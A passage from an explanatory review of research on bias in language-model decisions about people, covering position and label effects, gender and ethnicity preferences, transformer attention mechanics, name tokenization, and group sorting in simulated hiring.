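Comparing position bias with gender bias can also mislead, because position bias disadvantages a group only if its members tend to appear in the disadvantaged place. In a list sorted by surname, for example, Jefferson would always come before Olson. If the employer randomises the order, position bias affects both groups equally on average, while a gender preference still shifts the totals. Position bias is still unfair to individuals, since a better candidate can lose by being in the wrong place.

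### A wider range of decisions

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, covered far more models and situations. He gave 20 models pairs of documents about two people and asked them to choose one person. Being chosen was good for the person in twelve scenarios, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and bad in twelve others, such as a layoff or an eviction. He showed each pair twice, swapping the gender labels between the documents the second time. If the documents keep their places, the woman comes first once and second once, so the arithmetic is the same as for the order swap, except that *p* now also includes any difference in quality between the documents.

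In the favourable scenarios, the models chose women 56.4 per cent of the time over nearly 24,000 decisions. When Rozado removed the gender field and left only the names, the figure was 54.1 per cent. The models chose the person listed first 57.2 per cent of the time. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that his earlier study of 22 models and 70 professions also found preferences for women, in nearly all of them.

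Rozado's position effect isn't comparable with the much larger figure of 92.8 per cent in *Fragile Preferences*. Rozado measured how often the person listed first was chosen across all models and documents, so models that favour the second person offset those that favour the first. *Fragile Preferences* measured how often a model chose whichever position it favoured at each quality level, so opposite preferences don't cancel out.

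For unfavourable outcomes, the gender gap nearly vanished, with the models choosing men 51.3 per cent of the time. A general preference for women should have made men clearly more likely to be laid off or evicted. Position can't have hidden such an effect, because Rozado found that order mattered little or not at all in these scenarios, but large differences between the documents could have. The simpler explanation is that the preference depends on what the model is choosing people for.

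Ethnicity had far less influence. In the favourable scenarios, most models showed no significant difference. Pooled together, the models chose white candidates very slightly less often, but this difference disappeared without the explicit ethnicity field. In the unfavourable scenarios, no model showed a significant difference. These results average over many kinds of decision, so they don't rule out a preference in one kind, such as choosing an accountant.

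### Letter or place?

Researchers disagree about how much of *p* comes from the letter. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models and attributed most of it to letters. They measured how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the standard deviation across the four letters was 5.5 percentage points. They then scrambled the letters, so that "B" might label the first option or the last. This should have spread any effect of position evenly over the letters, but the standard deviation fell only to 5.1. When they instead removed the letters and had the model write out its answer, the standard deviation fell to 1.0.

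This is good evidence, though removing the letters also changed the form of the answer. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) made both changes at once. It replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, and the variance in accuracy across orderings fell to about a third of its original value. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from removing the letters and how much from writing out the answer.

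A strong order effect can occur without letters. The colour question in *Fragile Preferences* offered one colour "or" another, with no labels, and asked for the name of the colour. GPT-4o-mini still chose the first of the two most suitable colours 98 per cent of the time. In some models, letters seem to counteract the effect of position. Zheng and colleagues found that removing the letters slightly increased the bias of two Llama 2 models on some tests. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) studied a related task, in which models write multiple-choice questions, and found that removing the letters made models put the correct answer first more often.

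In August 2026, Ovcharov relabelled the options on his legal exam to test whether the letters "A" to "D" caused the bias. If they did, the bias should shift when other labels replace them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2 per cent of the time with Latin letters, 9.8 per cent with Cyrillic letters and 9.0 per cent with digits. Its preference for the last option varied more, between 31 and 48 per cent depending on the labels. He concludes that the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second".

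However, his labels always ran in their natural order. "A" and "1" are different tokens, but both mean "first in a series", and a model could avoid any label with that meaning. Only attaching "A" to a later option would rule this out. The experiment is strong evidence against a bias tied to one particular token, but weaker evidence that labels don't matter.

### How both findings can be true

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that a common measure of bias is a product of two quantities. The measure is the pooled bias, which records how unevenly a model's answers fall across the letters. If every option appears in every place equally often, then

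pooled bias = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which reordering the options changes which one the model chooses. The positional skew is how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across positions. Questions with a stable answer don't contribute to the skew, because an option that the model chooses in every position adds equally to the count for each.

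Two models can favour the first position equally overall even though order decides twice as many outcomes for one of them. Suppose two models are each given 100 pairs of applicants in both orders at temperature zero. Model A changes its choice when the order is swapped in 40 pairs, taking the first applicant both times in 30 of them and the second both times in 10. Model B changes its choice in only 20 pairs, and takes the first applicant both times in all of them. Both models choose the first applicant in 60 per cent of their answers, 10 points above an even split. This excess is the share of pairs in which the choice changes, multiplied by how far the first applicant's share of answers in those pairs exceeds half (0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 for model A and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 for model B).

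Two of the studies seem to disagree about GPT-3.5, but their results are compatible because they measured different things. Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied between letters, which depends on how many answers change and in which direction, and found that letters mattered most. Wei and colleagues counted only changed answers and found that order mattered more. On MMLU, exchanging the order changed 31 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers, while exchanging the letters changed 24 per cent. If a change of order pushes some answers towards the front and others towards the back, it can change many answers but leave little overall lean. A consistent letter preference can change fewer answers and still cause most of the lean. Neither study shows that this is what happened, and they used different versions of GPT-3.5.

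Ok and colleagues measured both quantities in 41 open models on 12 sets of questions. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, and flips occurred mostly on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. The skew followed each model's preference for particular letters, which was estimated on separate questions. Dividing out that preference reduced the skew but hardly changed the flip rate. Because "A" always comes first in their design, what they call a letter preference could equally be a preference for a position.

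When the question is hidden, a model has little to go on, so the share of its answers in each position shows its preference fairly directly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that preference stayed with the position when the labels changed, whereas for GPT-3.5 it seems to have come from the letters. Even two sizes of Llama 2 differed in this way, so there is little reason to expect the same result from every model. Anyone auditing a hiring system therefore needs to run the letter swap on the model it uses.

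Newer models are much less sensitive to order on questions with a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions on MMLU. With no examples in the prompt, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by 15.3 percentage points across positions, and GPT-5.2's by 3.6. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the variation in most models, and accuracy varied very little in models trained to reason at length. The improvement was less consistent in other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy still varied by 20.8 points in Chinese.

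It is unclear how far this applies to the accountancy prompt. When a model can identify the right answer, the large difference in content between the options can outweigh any effect of their position. Two equally qualified accountants offer no such difference, and Ok and colleagues found that answers flip most when the options are nearly tied.

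## How does the network come to favour early or nearby text?

Researchers have come closer to explaining the effect of position from inside the network than any other part of the accountancy result. Most of what a language model does depends on weights it learned from text, but engineers chose the two ways in which the order of the text enters the computation. A rule limits which tokens can influence each token, and a position encoding gives the network information about where tokens are or how far apart they are. Simple arithmetic shows that the rule favours early text, while the common encodings tend to favour text near the answer.

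### Two opposing pulls

The causal mask is the rule that keeps each token from attending to later ones. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, the network consists only of attention, and each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. In the first layer, token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives half its attention to token 1 and half to itself, and token 3 gives a third to each of the three. The model computes its answer from the last token, which weights all three equally, so early text has no advantage after the first layer.

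In the second layer, token 3 again takes a third from each token, but tokens 2 and 3 are now mixtures. What it takes from token 2 is already half token 1. The original tokens' shares in token 3 are now:

token 1: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.61
token 2: 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.28
token 3: 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11

Token 1 gets the largest share regardless of its content, because information from it has more routes to token 3, the last token. Over two layers, three routes lead to token 3 from token 1, two from token 2, and one from token 3 itself.

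Position encodings can pull the other way. One common type, ALiBi, lowers the match score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Suppose this halves the attention weight for each extra token of distance. In the first layer, token 3 then weights the three tokens 1 : 2 : 4, which gives shares of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. Repeating the calculation for more layers gives:

| Layers | Shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3, even attention | Shares with distance decay |
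|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.19 |

With decay, the nearest token has four times the share of the first token after one layer. Their shares are nearly equal after two layers, and the first token has the larger share after three.

### The general result

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this pattern doesn't depend on even attention. Their network has one attention operation per layer and no feed-forward blocks, and it replaces each token's vector at every layer. They also assume that the weights stay within fixed bounds, which ensures that no permitted attention weight falls below some positive number ε. Under the causal mask alone, the first token's share then approaches 1 as layers accumulate, whatever the text is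 about. After t + 1 layers, the share of token j is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C is a constant below 1. This describes what happens eventually, and it can say very little about a network of realistic depth. If attention weights can be as low as one in a million, the formula only guarantees that the fiftieth token's share after 80 layers is below about 99.6 per cent.

Their result for distance decay is more informative. If attention weakens by a factor of eᵐ for each token of distance, the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to the number of routes multiplied by the decay:

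(t + x choose x) × e^(−mx)

This peaks at about x = t/(eᵐ − 1). In the three-token example eᵐ is 2, so the formula gives peaks at distances of 0, 1 and 2 for one, two and three layers, matching the largest shares in the table. For a network with 32 layers and an m of 0.8, the value used in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the peak is about 25 tokens back. With an m of 0.01 it would be about 3,000 tokens back, so the first token would have the most influence in any short prompt.

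Many current models use another encoding, RoPE, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE can also weaken attention with distance, but much more gradually.

They then trained small networks on a retrieval task. Each prompt contained eight labelled items, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched a query. Even when the matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks did better on early items, and this bias grew with more layers. Both encodings reduced it. But the "lost in the middle" pattern, in which networks retrieve items well from both ends of the prompt and poorly from the middle, appeared only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. So a network's design can produce a bias even when the training data favours no position, and the data can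 change which positions the bias favours.

### Why the first token doesn't take over

In measurements of real models, the influence doesn't all collapse onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. One likely reason is that real layers add to a token's vector instead of replacing it. If each layer keeps half of the existing vector and takes the other half from even attention, the shares in the three-token example become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 after two layers. The last token has the most influence and the middle one the least, even without distance decay.

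Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same dip in a 24-layer network with random weights, before any training. The test measured how much a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens would change the final activation. Removing RoPE made almost no difference. The ratio of the highest influence to the lowest was about 100 before training and about 1,000 after. Chowdhury takes this as evidence that ordinary training doesn't overcome the built-in dip. Training may have deepened it because the beginning and end of a text are often useful for predicting what comes next.

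The best test so far comes from Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. In ten trained models, they measured how much each layer keeps of the existing vectors and how much it adds through attention. They used these measurements to predict how strongly each input token influences the model's next word. For the models with ALiBi, the prediction ignored the content of the text entirely. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average gap between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. (A gap of 0 means the two profiles are identical, and 1 means that all the influence is at opposite ends.)

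Herasimchyk and colleagues also intervened on six models, multiplying the output of every attention block by 0.8 or 1.2 after predicting whether the first 26 and last 26 tokens would gain or lose influence. All 24 predictions had the right direction, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero and most changes were smaller than predicted. This comes close to an interpretable cause, and it holds across several models and kinds of text. But it predicts influence, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task performance to future work.

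### Removing order from the computation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, went further and made a model's output independent of order. Their method, PINE, needs no retraining. The user marks the pieces of text whose order shouldn't matter, which they call documents, and the method makes two changes in every layer:

- **Attention:** Every document can take in information from every other document, including later ones. Within a document the causal mask stays, because word order matters there.
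- **Positions:** When a document is taking in information, the method treats it as the last one. It places the other documents by how well they match, ignoring position, with the best match nearest.

Neither step uses the order of the documents in the prompt, so the output is the same for every order. In the accountancy prompt, the documents could be the sentences "Candidate A is Claire Olson" and "Candidate B is Latoya Jefferson". Swapping them would not change the output, so the effect of place, *s*, would be exactly zero. The effects of the letter and the group would remain, because each name would keep its letter.

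Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. These are some of the accuracies on its reasoning questions, in per cent, with the halfway point between the two fixed orders added:

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Halfway | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
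| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

PINE's reported gains are 8 to 10 percentage points in most cases, measured against the random order. But a random order should score about halfway between the two fixed orders, and for both Llama models it scored below both. Compared with the halfway point, PINE's gain is about 3.5 points for the larger Llama model and almost nothing for the smaller one. On all of RewardBench, the change from the random order ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 5. PINE also took roughly twice as long to run, or eight times as long on a task with 20 documents.

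The removal of order effects follows from a proof, so it doesn't depend on these accuracies. The proof confirms that order enters only through the mask and the position encoding, but it doesn't explain how order affects a particular model. The smallest and largest Qwen models both have a causal mask and the same type of position encoding, yet in the table the smallest does much better when the right response comes second, and the largest does much better when it comes first.

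In another experiment, Wang and colleagues separated the effects of causal attention and RoPE. They gave Llama 3 8B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and blocked attention between documents while keeping RoPE. The remaining bias generally favoured documents near the end. Comparison with the normal run suggested that causal attention had favoured more distant documents.

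*One Bias After Another* (2026) makes a rougher comparison using reward models, which score other models' answers during training. DeBERTa, which has no causal mask, strongly favoured the last option, while all the others favoured the first over the last. This is consistent with the mask making models favour early text, but DeBERTa also differs from the others in many other ways.

Training can also teach the network something like a rule about position. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) found components of the activations that change steadily with a token's position, and linked them to the causal mask. If later layers can use these components to tell which option came first, training could make the network favour either the earlier or the later option.

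### From the design to particular heads

If a model learned such a rule, some of its parts must implement it. In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for those parts in three sizes of Qwen2.5. They asked each model which of two large American companies was the better investment, using ten criteria such as growth, dividends and risk, and presented every pair in both orders. The models answered with the company's stock symbol, so a preference for the label "A" or "B" couldn't affect the result.

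In the smallest model, being listed first typically raised a company's chance of being chosen by 62 to 83 percentage points, depending on the criterion. In the largest, with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the effect was 8 points or less for nine of the ten criteria, but 28 for risk. When the researchers used a system prompt to tell the largest model that it was a conservative investment adviser, being listed first instead lowered a company's chance by about 49 points on the growth criterion. The mask and the position encoding were the same with and without this prompt, so they can't explain the reversal by themselves.

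Dimino and colleagues traced the bias by switching off attention heads, the parallel attention operations in each layer, one at a time and measuring how the difference between the two companies' scores changed. The heads with the largest effects were mostly in the middle and later layers. A few of them recurred across all the criteria, five in each of the smaller models and thirteen in the largest. Dimino and colleagues call these "universal positional bias heads".

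The name is stronger than the evidence supports. Only about 40 to 46 per cent of the influential heads were the same for both wordings of the question. A head that carries a judgement about the companies themselves would also change the difference between their scores, unless the results are averaged over both orders. One of the paper's internal measures suggests that the middle-sized model slightly favours the second company, although its choices strongly favour the first. The paper also leaves methods for reducing the bias to later work, so it doesn't show that changing these heads would make the choices fair.

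### How a choice becomes a letter

In the accountancy prompt, the network must also turn its preference for a candidate into "A" or "B". Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied this step in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They found heads that, at the last token, attend strongly to the letter of the correct option and copy it into the output scores. Of 5,200 heads and feed-forward blocks, 45 accounted for almost all of the model's ability to give the right letter. Earlier heads supply the information about which option is correct.

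The copying heads seem to pick out the letter partly by its place in a series. Lieberum and colleagues identified a signal that roughly means "the nth item in a list". It explained the heads' behaviour well when the options were labelled A to D, but only partly when the labels were random letters. This may be one reason letter and place are hard to separate. If a head responds to the first item in a list, an "A" at the top matches both by its letter and by its place.

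Similar heads appear in later models. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) studies "select-and-copy" heads in models including Llama 3.1 8B. These heads choose a label by the meaning of its option instead of its position. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images and found that the choice of labels affects how reliably attention picks out an option. Models often became less accurate when the tokenizer merged the bracket and letter in "(A)" into one token. A copying head would then have no separate "A" in the prompt to copy.

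Copying explains how a preference appears in the output, but not why the network has it. An attention head that copies the favoured candidate's letter would work the same way whether the network favoured her for her experience, her place in the list or her race.

### Influence is not preference

The theory of the mask and distance decay describes how much each token affects the output, but not whether that effect helps or harms a candidate. Suppose the first candidate's details get a weight of 0.6 and the second's get 0.4. If both candidates' details are worth +2 compared with some standard, their scores are 1.2 and 0.8, and the first wins. If the details are worth −2, the scores are −1.2 and −0.8, and the second wins. Some models switch from favouring the first candidate to favouring the last as résumés get weaker. Unequal influence could contribute to this switch, but only if the model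 also compares each candidate with a standard. Neither the mask nor the position encoding supplies one, so the theory alone doesn't predict the switch.

It is also hard to say which accountant the built-in bias would help. In a chat program, the input usually begins with special markers and the operator's instructions, so neither accountant appears in the first tokens. Olson's and Jefferson's names are only a few tokens apart. Olson's name has slightly more influence if both come before the low point of the influence curve, and Jefferson's does if both come after it. To find out which, a researcher would have to measure the curve for that model and prompt. Such a small difference also might not explain a position effect as large as the 1.19 in the worked example.

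The mask and the distance penalty also don't depend on what a name suggests about race. If Jefferson and Olson swap places, each gets the influence of her new place, apart from small shifts when one name takes more tokens than the other. The theory can explain some of the position effect, but not the advantage of 0.41 in log-odds that Olson has in either place.

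## Do the tokens of a name, or the training data behind them, explain the bias?

Claire Olson's remaining advantage of 0.41 could come from the frequency or tokenization of her first name rather than from race, the obvious explanation. "Claire" is more common than "Latoya" in English text, and most vocabularies probably contain it as a single token, whereas many would split "Latoya" into two or three. A model that responded only to either of these differences could still appear to prefer white applicants.

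### From frequency to tokens

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training the model. In the most common method, byte-pair encoding, a program starts with single characters as its tokens, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A frequent name becomes one token before the vocabulary fills up, while a rare name stays split into several. The result differs between models. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) points out that "Nancy" is one token for BERT, an early model from Google, but two ("N" and "ancy") for GPT-2.

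A single-token name has its own stored vector, which training adjusts when the name occurs. When a name is split into several tokens, the model has to combine pieces that also appear in unrelated words. The model also has less text from which to learn about people with rare names.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked almost half a million first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12, and 23,095 were in at least one. Among some 7,500 fairly common names with a clear link to one group, 47 per cent of white names were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 18 per cent of Black names. The share was 50 per cent for men's names and 26 per cent for women's. It was highest for white men's names, at 65 per cent, and lowest for Black women's, at 12 per cent.

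After adjustment for frequency, length and gender, a Black name still had only 0.42 times the odds of a white name of being a single token. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 0.24, so the adjustment accounts for about two-fifths of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest may also reflect frequency rather than a separate effect of race, because the adjustment used name counts among Florida voters, whereas a tokenizer depends on how often names appear in text. Wolfe and Caliskan showed in 2021 that white men's names occur most often in training text.

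### Holding token count or race fixed

An and Rudinger tested whether the number of tokens in a name could explain differences that look racial. They used models trained on Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The right answers shouldn't depend on the characters' names. They chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and token count.

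For each name, the researchers measured how often the model chose a wrong answer that contained a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the story, the model chose 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", a success rate of a little over 3 per cent for those answers. The researchers repeated this for hundreds of words and called the resulting list of rates the name's success-rate vector.

They then checked whether they could tell two groups of names apart by these vectors alone. They averaged three randomly chosen vectors from each group to find its centre, assigned every name to the nearer centre, and calculated the percentage of names assigned to the right group. A result near 50 per cent would mean the model treats the two groups alike. To test for significance, they reshuffled the names between the groups 10,000 times and compared the results.

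Neither race nor token count accounted for the other's effect. In BERT, single-token names of Black women separated perfectly from single-token names of white women. Among Black women's names, those of one token also separated from those of three. There were exceptions (single-token names of Asian men and Asian women were indistinguishable), and the results were weaker for GPT-2 and another early model, RoBERTa.

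The method can detect that a model treats groups differently, but not which group it favours. An and Rudinger also grouped names by race, gender and token count but not by frequency, so two sets of single-token names could still differ in how common they are.

An and Rudinger next tried to remove the differences by counterfactual data augmentation. They copied the training questions with new names until each kind of name appeared equally often, which made the training set 16 times larger, and retrained BERT on it. The groups remained almost as easy to tell apart as before. An and Rudinger concluded that the differences arise mainly in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when a model learns from general text.

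That is plausible, but the experiment tests it only indirectly. Balanced names don't teach the model any new bias, but they may do little to undo the bias it has already learned. If a name changes only a few answers in a hundred, correcting them barely improves the model's score in training. A direct test would balance the names in the pretraining text, which An and Rudinger left as an open question.

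### Token count in newer models

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tested five small, more recent open models. The models chose which of two first names better fitted a sentence, such as one about the next director of ten teams. Across 300,000 responses, the names chosen most often had about the same number of tokens as the rest, so the researchers left token count out of their statistical analysis.

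This evidence against token count is limited because all the names came from the 500 most popular for their decade and gender, which excludes most of the rare names that tokenizers split into several pieces. Popularity mattered even within this narrow range. Moving the more popular name to second place raised the log-odds of the second name in all five models, by 0.03 to 0.58.

The effect of race was less consistent. Bhetwal and colleagues' estimates show a preference for white names in only three models (0.11 to 0.19) and are slightly negative for the Llama and Gemma models, yet they conclude that all the models lean towards white names. Some of the sentences also make a preference reasonable, because someone celebrating a 45th birthday, for example, is more likely to have a name that was popular in the 1980s.

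Nayeem and Rafiei isolated token count more carefully. They built 200 pairs of names, each from a single racial and gender group, and matched them on frequency, length and how strongly they signal the group. One name in each pair was a single token in three open models, and the other took two or three tokens. They then measured how readily each name brought favourable words to mind, so to speak, by reading off the probabilities that an intermediate layer gives to a set of adjectives:

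score = Σ P(adjective) × weight

For a fellowship application, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. If the model gives these words probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 for one name, that name's score is the weighted sum, 1.34. If the probabilities for another name are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, its score is 0.94.

Single-token names scored systematically differently from split names in all eight racial and gender groups, and the gaps found with one set of names predicted the gaps for new names. Race can't explain these gaps, since both names in a pair signal the same group. But they could produce a racial gap, because tokenizers split Black names more often.

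When Nayeem and Rafiei pushed the models' activations in the direction that raises or lowers these scores, the models' later choices shifted, so associations of this kind can affect choices. The natural difference between two names may be too small to have this effect. Nayeem and Rafiei also don't treat token count as the proven cause, because nobody outside the developers knows how often each name occurred in the training text.

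Asking a model for its opinions is a poor way to measure its associations. Bhetwal and colleagues cite a study by Bai and others (2025) in which GPT-4 refused to endorse the statement that women are bad at managing people, but still preferred men's names for leading a management workshop.

### Two names from the same group

One result from the résumé study that also measured order effects is hard to explain in any of these ways. Yin and colleagues drew their names from lists of common first and last names of white Americans, so that differences in race or ethnicity couldn't influence the choice. Claude 3 Haiku still chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 direct comparisons (64 per cent), with résumé and order balanced. The preference is about 0.58 in log-odds, larger than the 0.41 in the accountancy example.

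The preference also appeared in choices between three candidates, where Christopher Taylor won 62 times and Andrew Harris 9, compared with the 32 wins expected for each name by chance. Yin and colleagues had picked the names for the two-way comparisons at random before they looked at these figures. Llama 3 8B also favoured Christopher Taylor among the four men in the two-way comparisons. GPT-4o-mini showed no name preference in the three-way choices and only a marginal one in the two-way choices, where Andrew Harris came last.

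Token count is an unlikely cause, because all four words are very common. Gender and race can't explain the result either. Claude 3 Haiku's most and least chosen names offer weak evidence that surnames matter. Both people called Harris are among its five least chosen names, and both people called Clark are among its five most chosen. If surnames made no difference, two people with the same surname would appear in one such list about a third of the time, and in both lists about one time in nine. Pairing every first name with every surname would test whether the preference follows "Harris".

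Preferences like this also limit what we can conclude from comparing Olson and Jefferson. Suppose names within one group differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds. With one name per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.4 × √2 = 0.57, so an advantage of 0.41 could easily come from the choice of names. With 20 names per group, the standard error falls to 0.4 × √(2/20) = 0.13, and an advantage of 0.41 would be good evidence of a preference between groups.

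### Groups with no history

Using invented groups avoids the influence of what a model has already read about real ones. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring consultant in a fictional city with four groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each group applied for a job. The model picked one of them and was told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

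The jobs fell into four classes, represented by lawyers, doctors, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how far a model sorted the groups into classes, Wu and colleagues used

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs

The entropy of a group's jobs is 2 bits if they are spread evenly over the four classes and zero if they are all in one class. The index therefore runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete sorting. Random hiring gives 0.25, because 40 hires never spread out perfectly. People who played the same game scored 0.84. The most advanced models tested averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models generally sorted more than their predecessors.

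Wu and colleagues propose that the bias comes from too little exploration. If a Tufa doctor succeeds early on, the model keeps hiring Tufa doctors and never learns that a Weki doctor would have done as well. Nine out of ten hires succeed, so nearly any first guess looks right.

The invented names may instead have already carried some association. To check, Wu and colleagues measured how much a group's jobs differed between runs, where 0 means the same mix of jobs each time and 1 means no overlap. The average was 0.52. If chance matched groups to jobs, a group would be in the same class in about a quarter of pairs of runs, so the difference between runs should be roughly three-quarters of the difference between groups within a run. The difference between groups averaged 0.69, and three-quarters of that is 0.52, so on average the results closely match chance.

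Two models fit less well. For o3, the same calculation predicts about 0.60, but the measured value was 0.48. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning first, it sorted the groups almost completely, but its value was only 0.30, so the same groups tended to get the same jobs each time. The published prompt lists the four groups in a fixed order, which could produce this pattern as easily as the sound of the names could.

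Wu and colleagues tested the exploration account by changing the conditions. Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent, so that a first guess was much less likely to look right, reduced the sorting, but some models still sorted more than random hiring would. A bonus for variety reduced sorting more reliably than asking the models to be fair. The bonus was 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of job. Almost every model except Gemini then sorted less than random hiring would.

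This comes close to an interpretable cause. An even stronger test would be to script the early successes and failures and predict which group ends up in which job. The experiment is also an extreme case, because the models had only a group label for each applicant, and sorting by group didn't lower their expected success rate, since every applicant was equally likely to succeed. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70.

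The accountancy prompt contains no earlier hires, so this mechanism can't explain the preference for Olson. It could affect hiring software that keeps a record of past decisions, and a test with single prompts would miss it.

### Us and them

Psychologists have long known that people favour their own group even when the groups are assigned by coin toss. In these minimal-group experiments, participants divide points between one member of each group. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a version with 64 AI agents in two arbitrary groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide the points, ranging from favouring one recipient to favouring the other. The agents consistently favoured their own group, but this bias disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human.

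They attribute the favouritism to patterns in human writing, and its disappearance to a learned norm about how to treat people. Their experiment shows that the description of the other group affects the favouritism, but it doesn't test where either tendency came from.

Refusals make such results harder to interpret. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave a similar task to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the model often refused to divide the points. When the groups were those of the classic experiment, supposedly based on a taste for Klee or Kandinsky, it refused 14 per cent of the time if the prompt presented the task as routine and 24 per cent if the prompt named the experiment. With fictional groups assigned by coin toss, naming the experiment instead lowered refusals from 19 to 10 per cent. Adding one sentence that described the model as either agreeable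 or disagreeable cut refusals to between 0 and 4 per cent.

Bose measured favouritism as the extra points for the model's own group, divided by all the points available. When the prompt named the classic experiment, this was between 0.22 and 0.25 for the model with no personality sentence and for the agreeable one. The figure leaves out refusals, which Bose's software at first recorded as unreadable answers because it couldn't process their curly apostrophes. Suppose the figure is 0.23 and the model refuses 24 per cent of the time. The true figure would be 0.41 if the missing answers had all given every point to the model's own group, and −0.07 if they had given every point to the other group. Comparing two conditions with different refusal rates is therefore unsafe.

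Naming an experiment can also create the effect it is famous for. In the same study, gpt-oss-120B never agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it did so 83 per cent of the time when the prompt called the task the Asch conformity experiment. The model may have been reproducing the result described in its training data.

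### Copying a bias from a description

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied this kind of copying in GPT-4o and a Qwen model. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two had equal value but that people preferred one of them. The models came to prefer it too. Their preference was about as strong when the reported choices revealed no preference as when they did. For example, people who took 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas could simply have been choosing the larger amount. The models' preference weakened, but didn't disappear, when acting on it would have halved the expected winnings.

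In another test, the models read about gamblers who were either unusually wary of losses or unusually willing to risk them, and then made similar bets themselves. They copied the gamblers about as much when the description covered 43 people as when it covered 10,583.

The models also copied a tendency that a text explicitly called a bias. After reading the summary of a paper that estimated that people weight losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily, compared with 1.09 times without a paper. Qwen moved in the same direction but much less. The instructions may have encouraged the copying, since they told the models to answer using only the information provided.

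The training data probably also includes many reports of discrimination in hiring. Nayeem and Rafiei cite a well-known one in which applicants with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. If models absorb biases even from text that criticises those biases, such reports could strengthen the preference for Olson. But Yechiam and Tarabeih put the descriptions in the prompt, not in the training data, and the choices were about money. Simple copying also does not easily explain why some models favour women in hiring or show hardly any difference by ethnicity.

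### Tracing a preference to documents

Training a model on more text and seeing what changes is the clearest way to show that training data can cause a group preference. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that further training on tweets by American partisans gave models the biases of those tweets. Such text is therefore enough to produce a bias, but a model without this extra training could have got its biases from different material.

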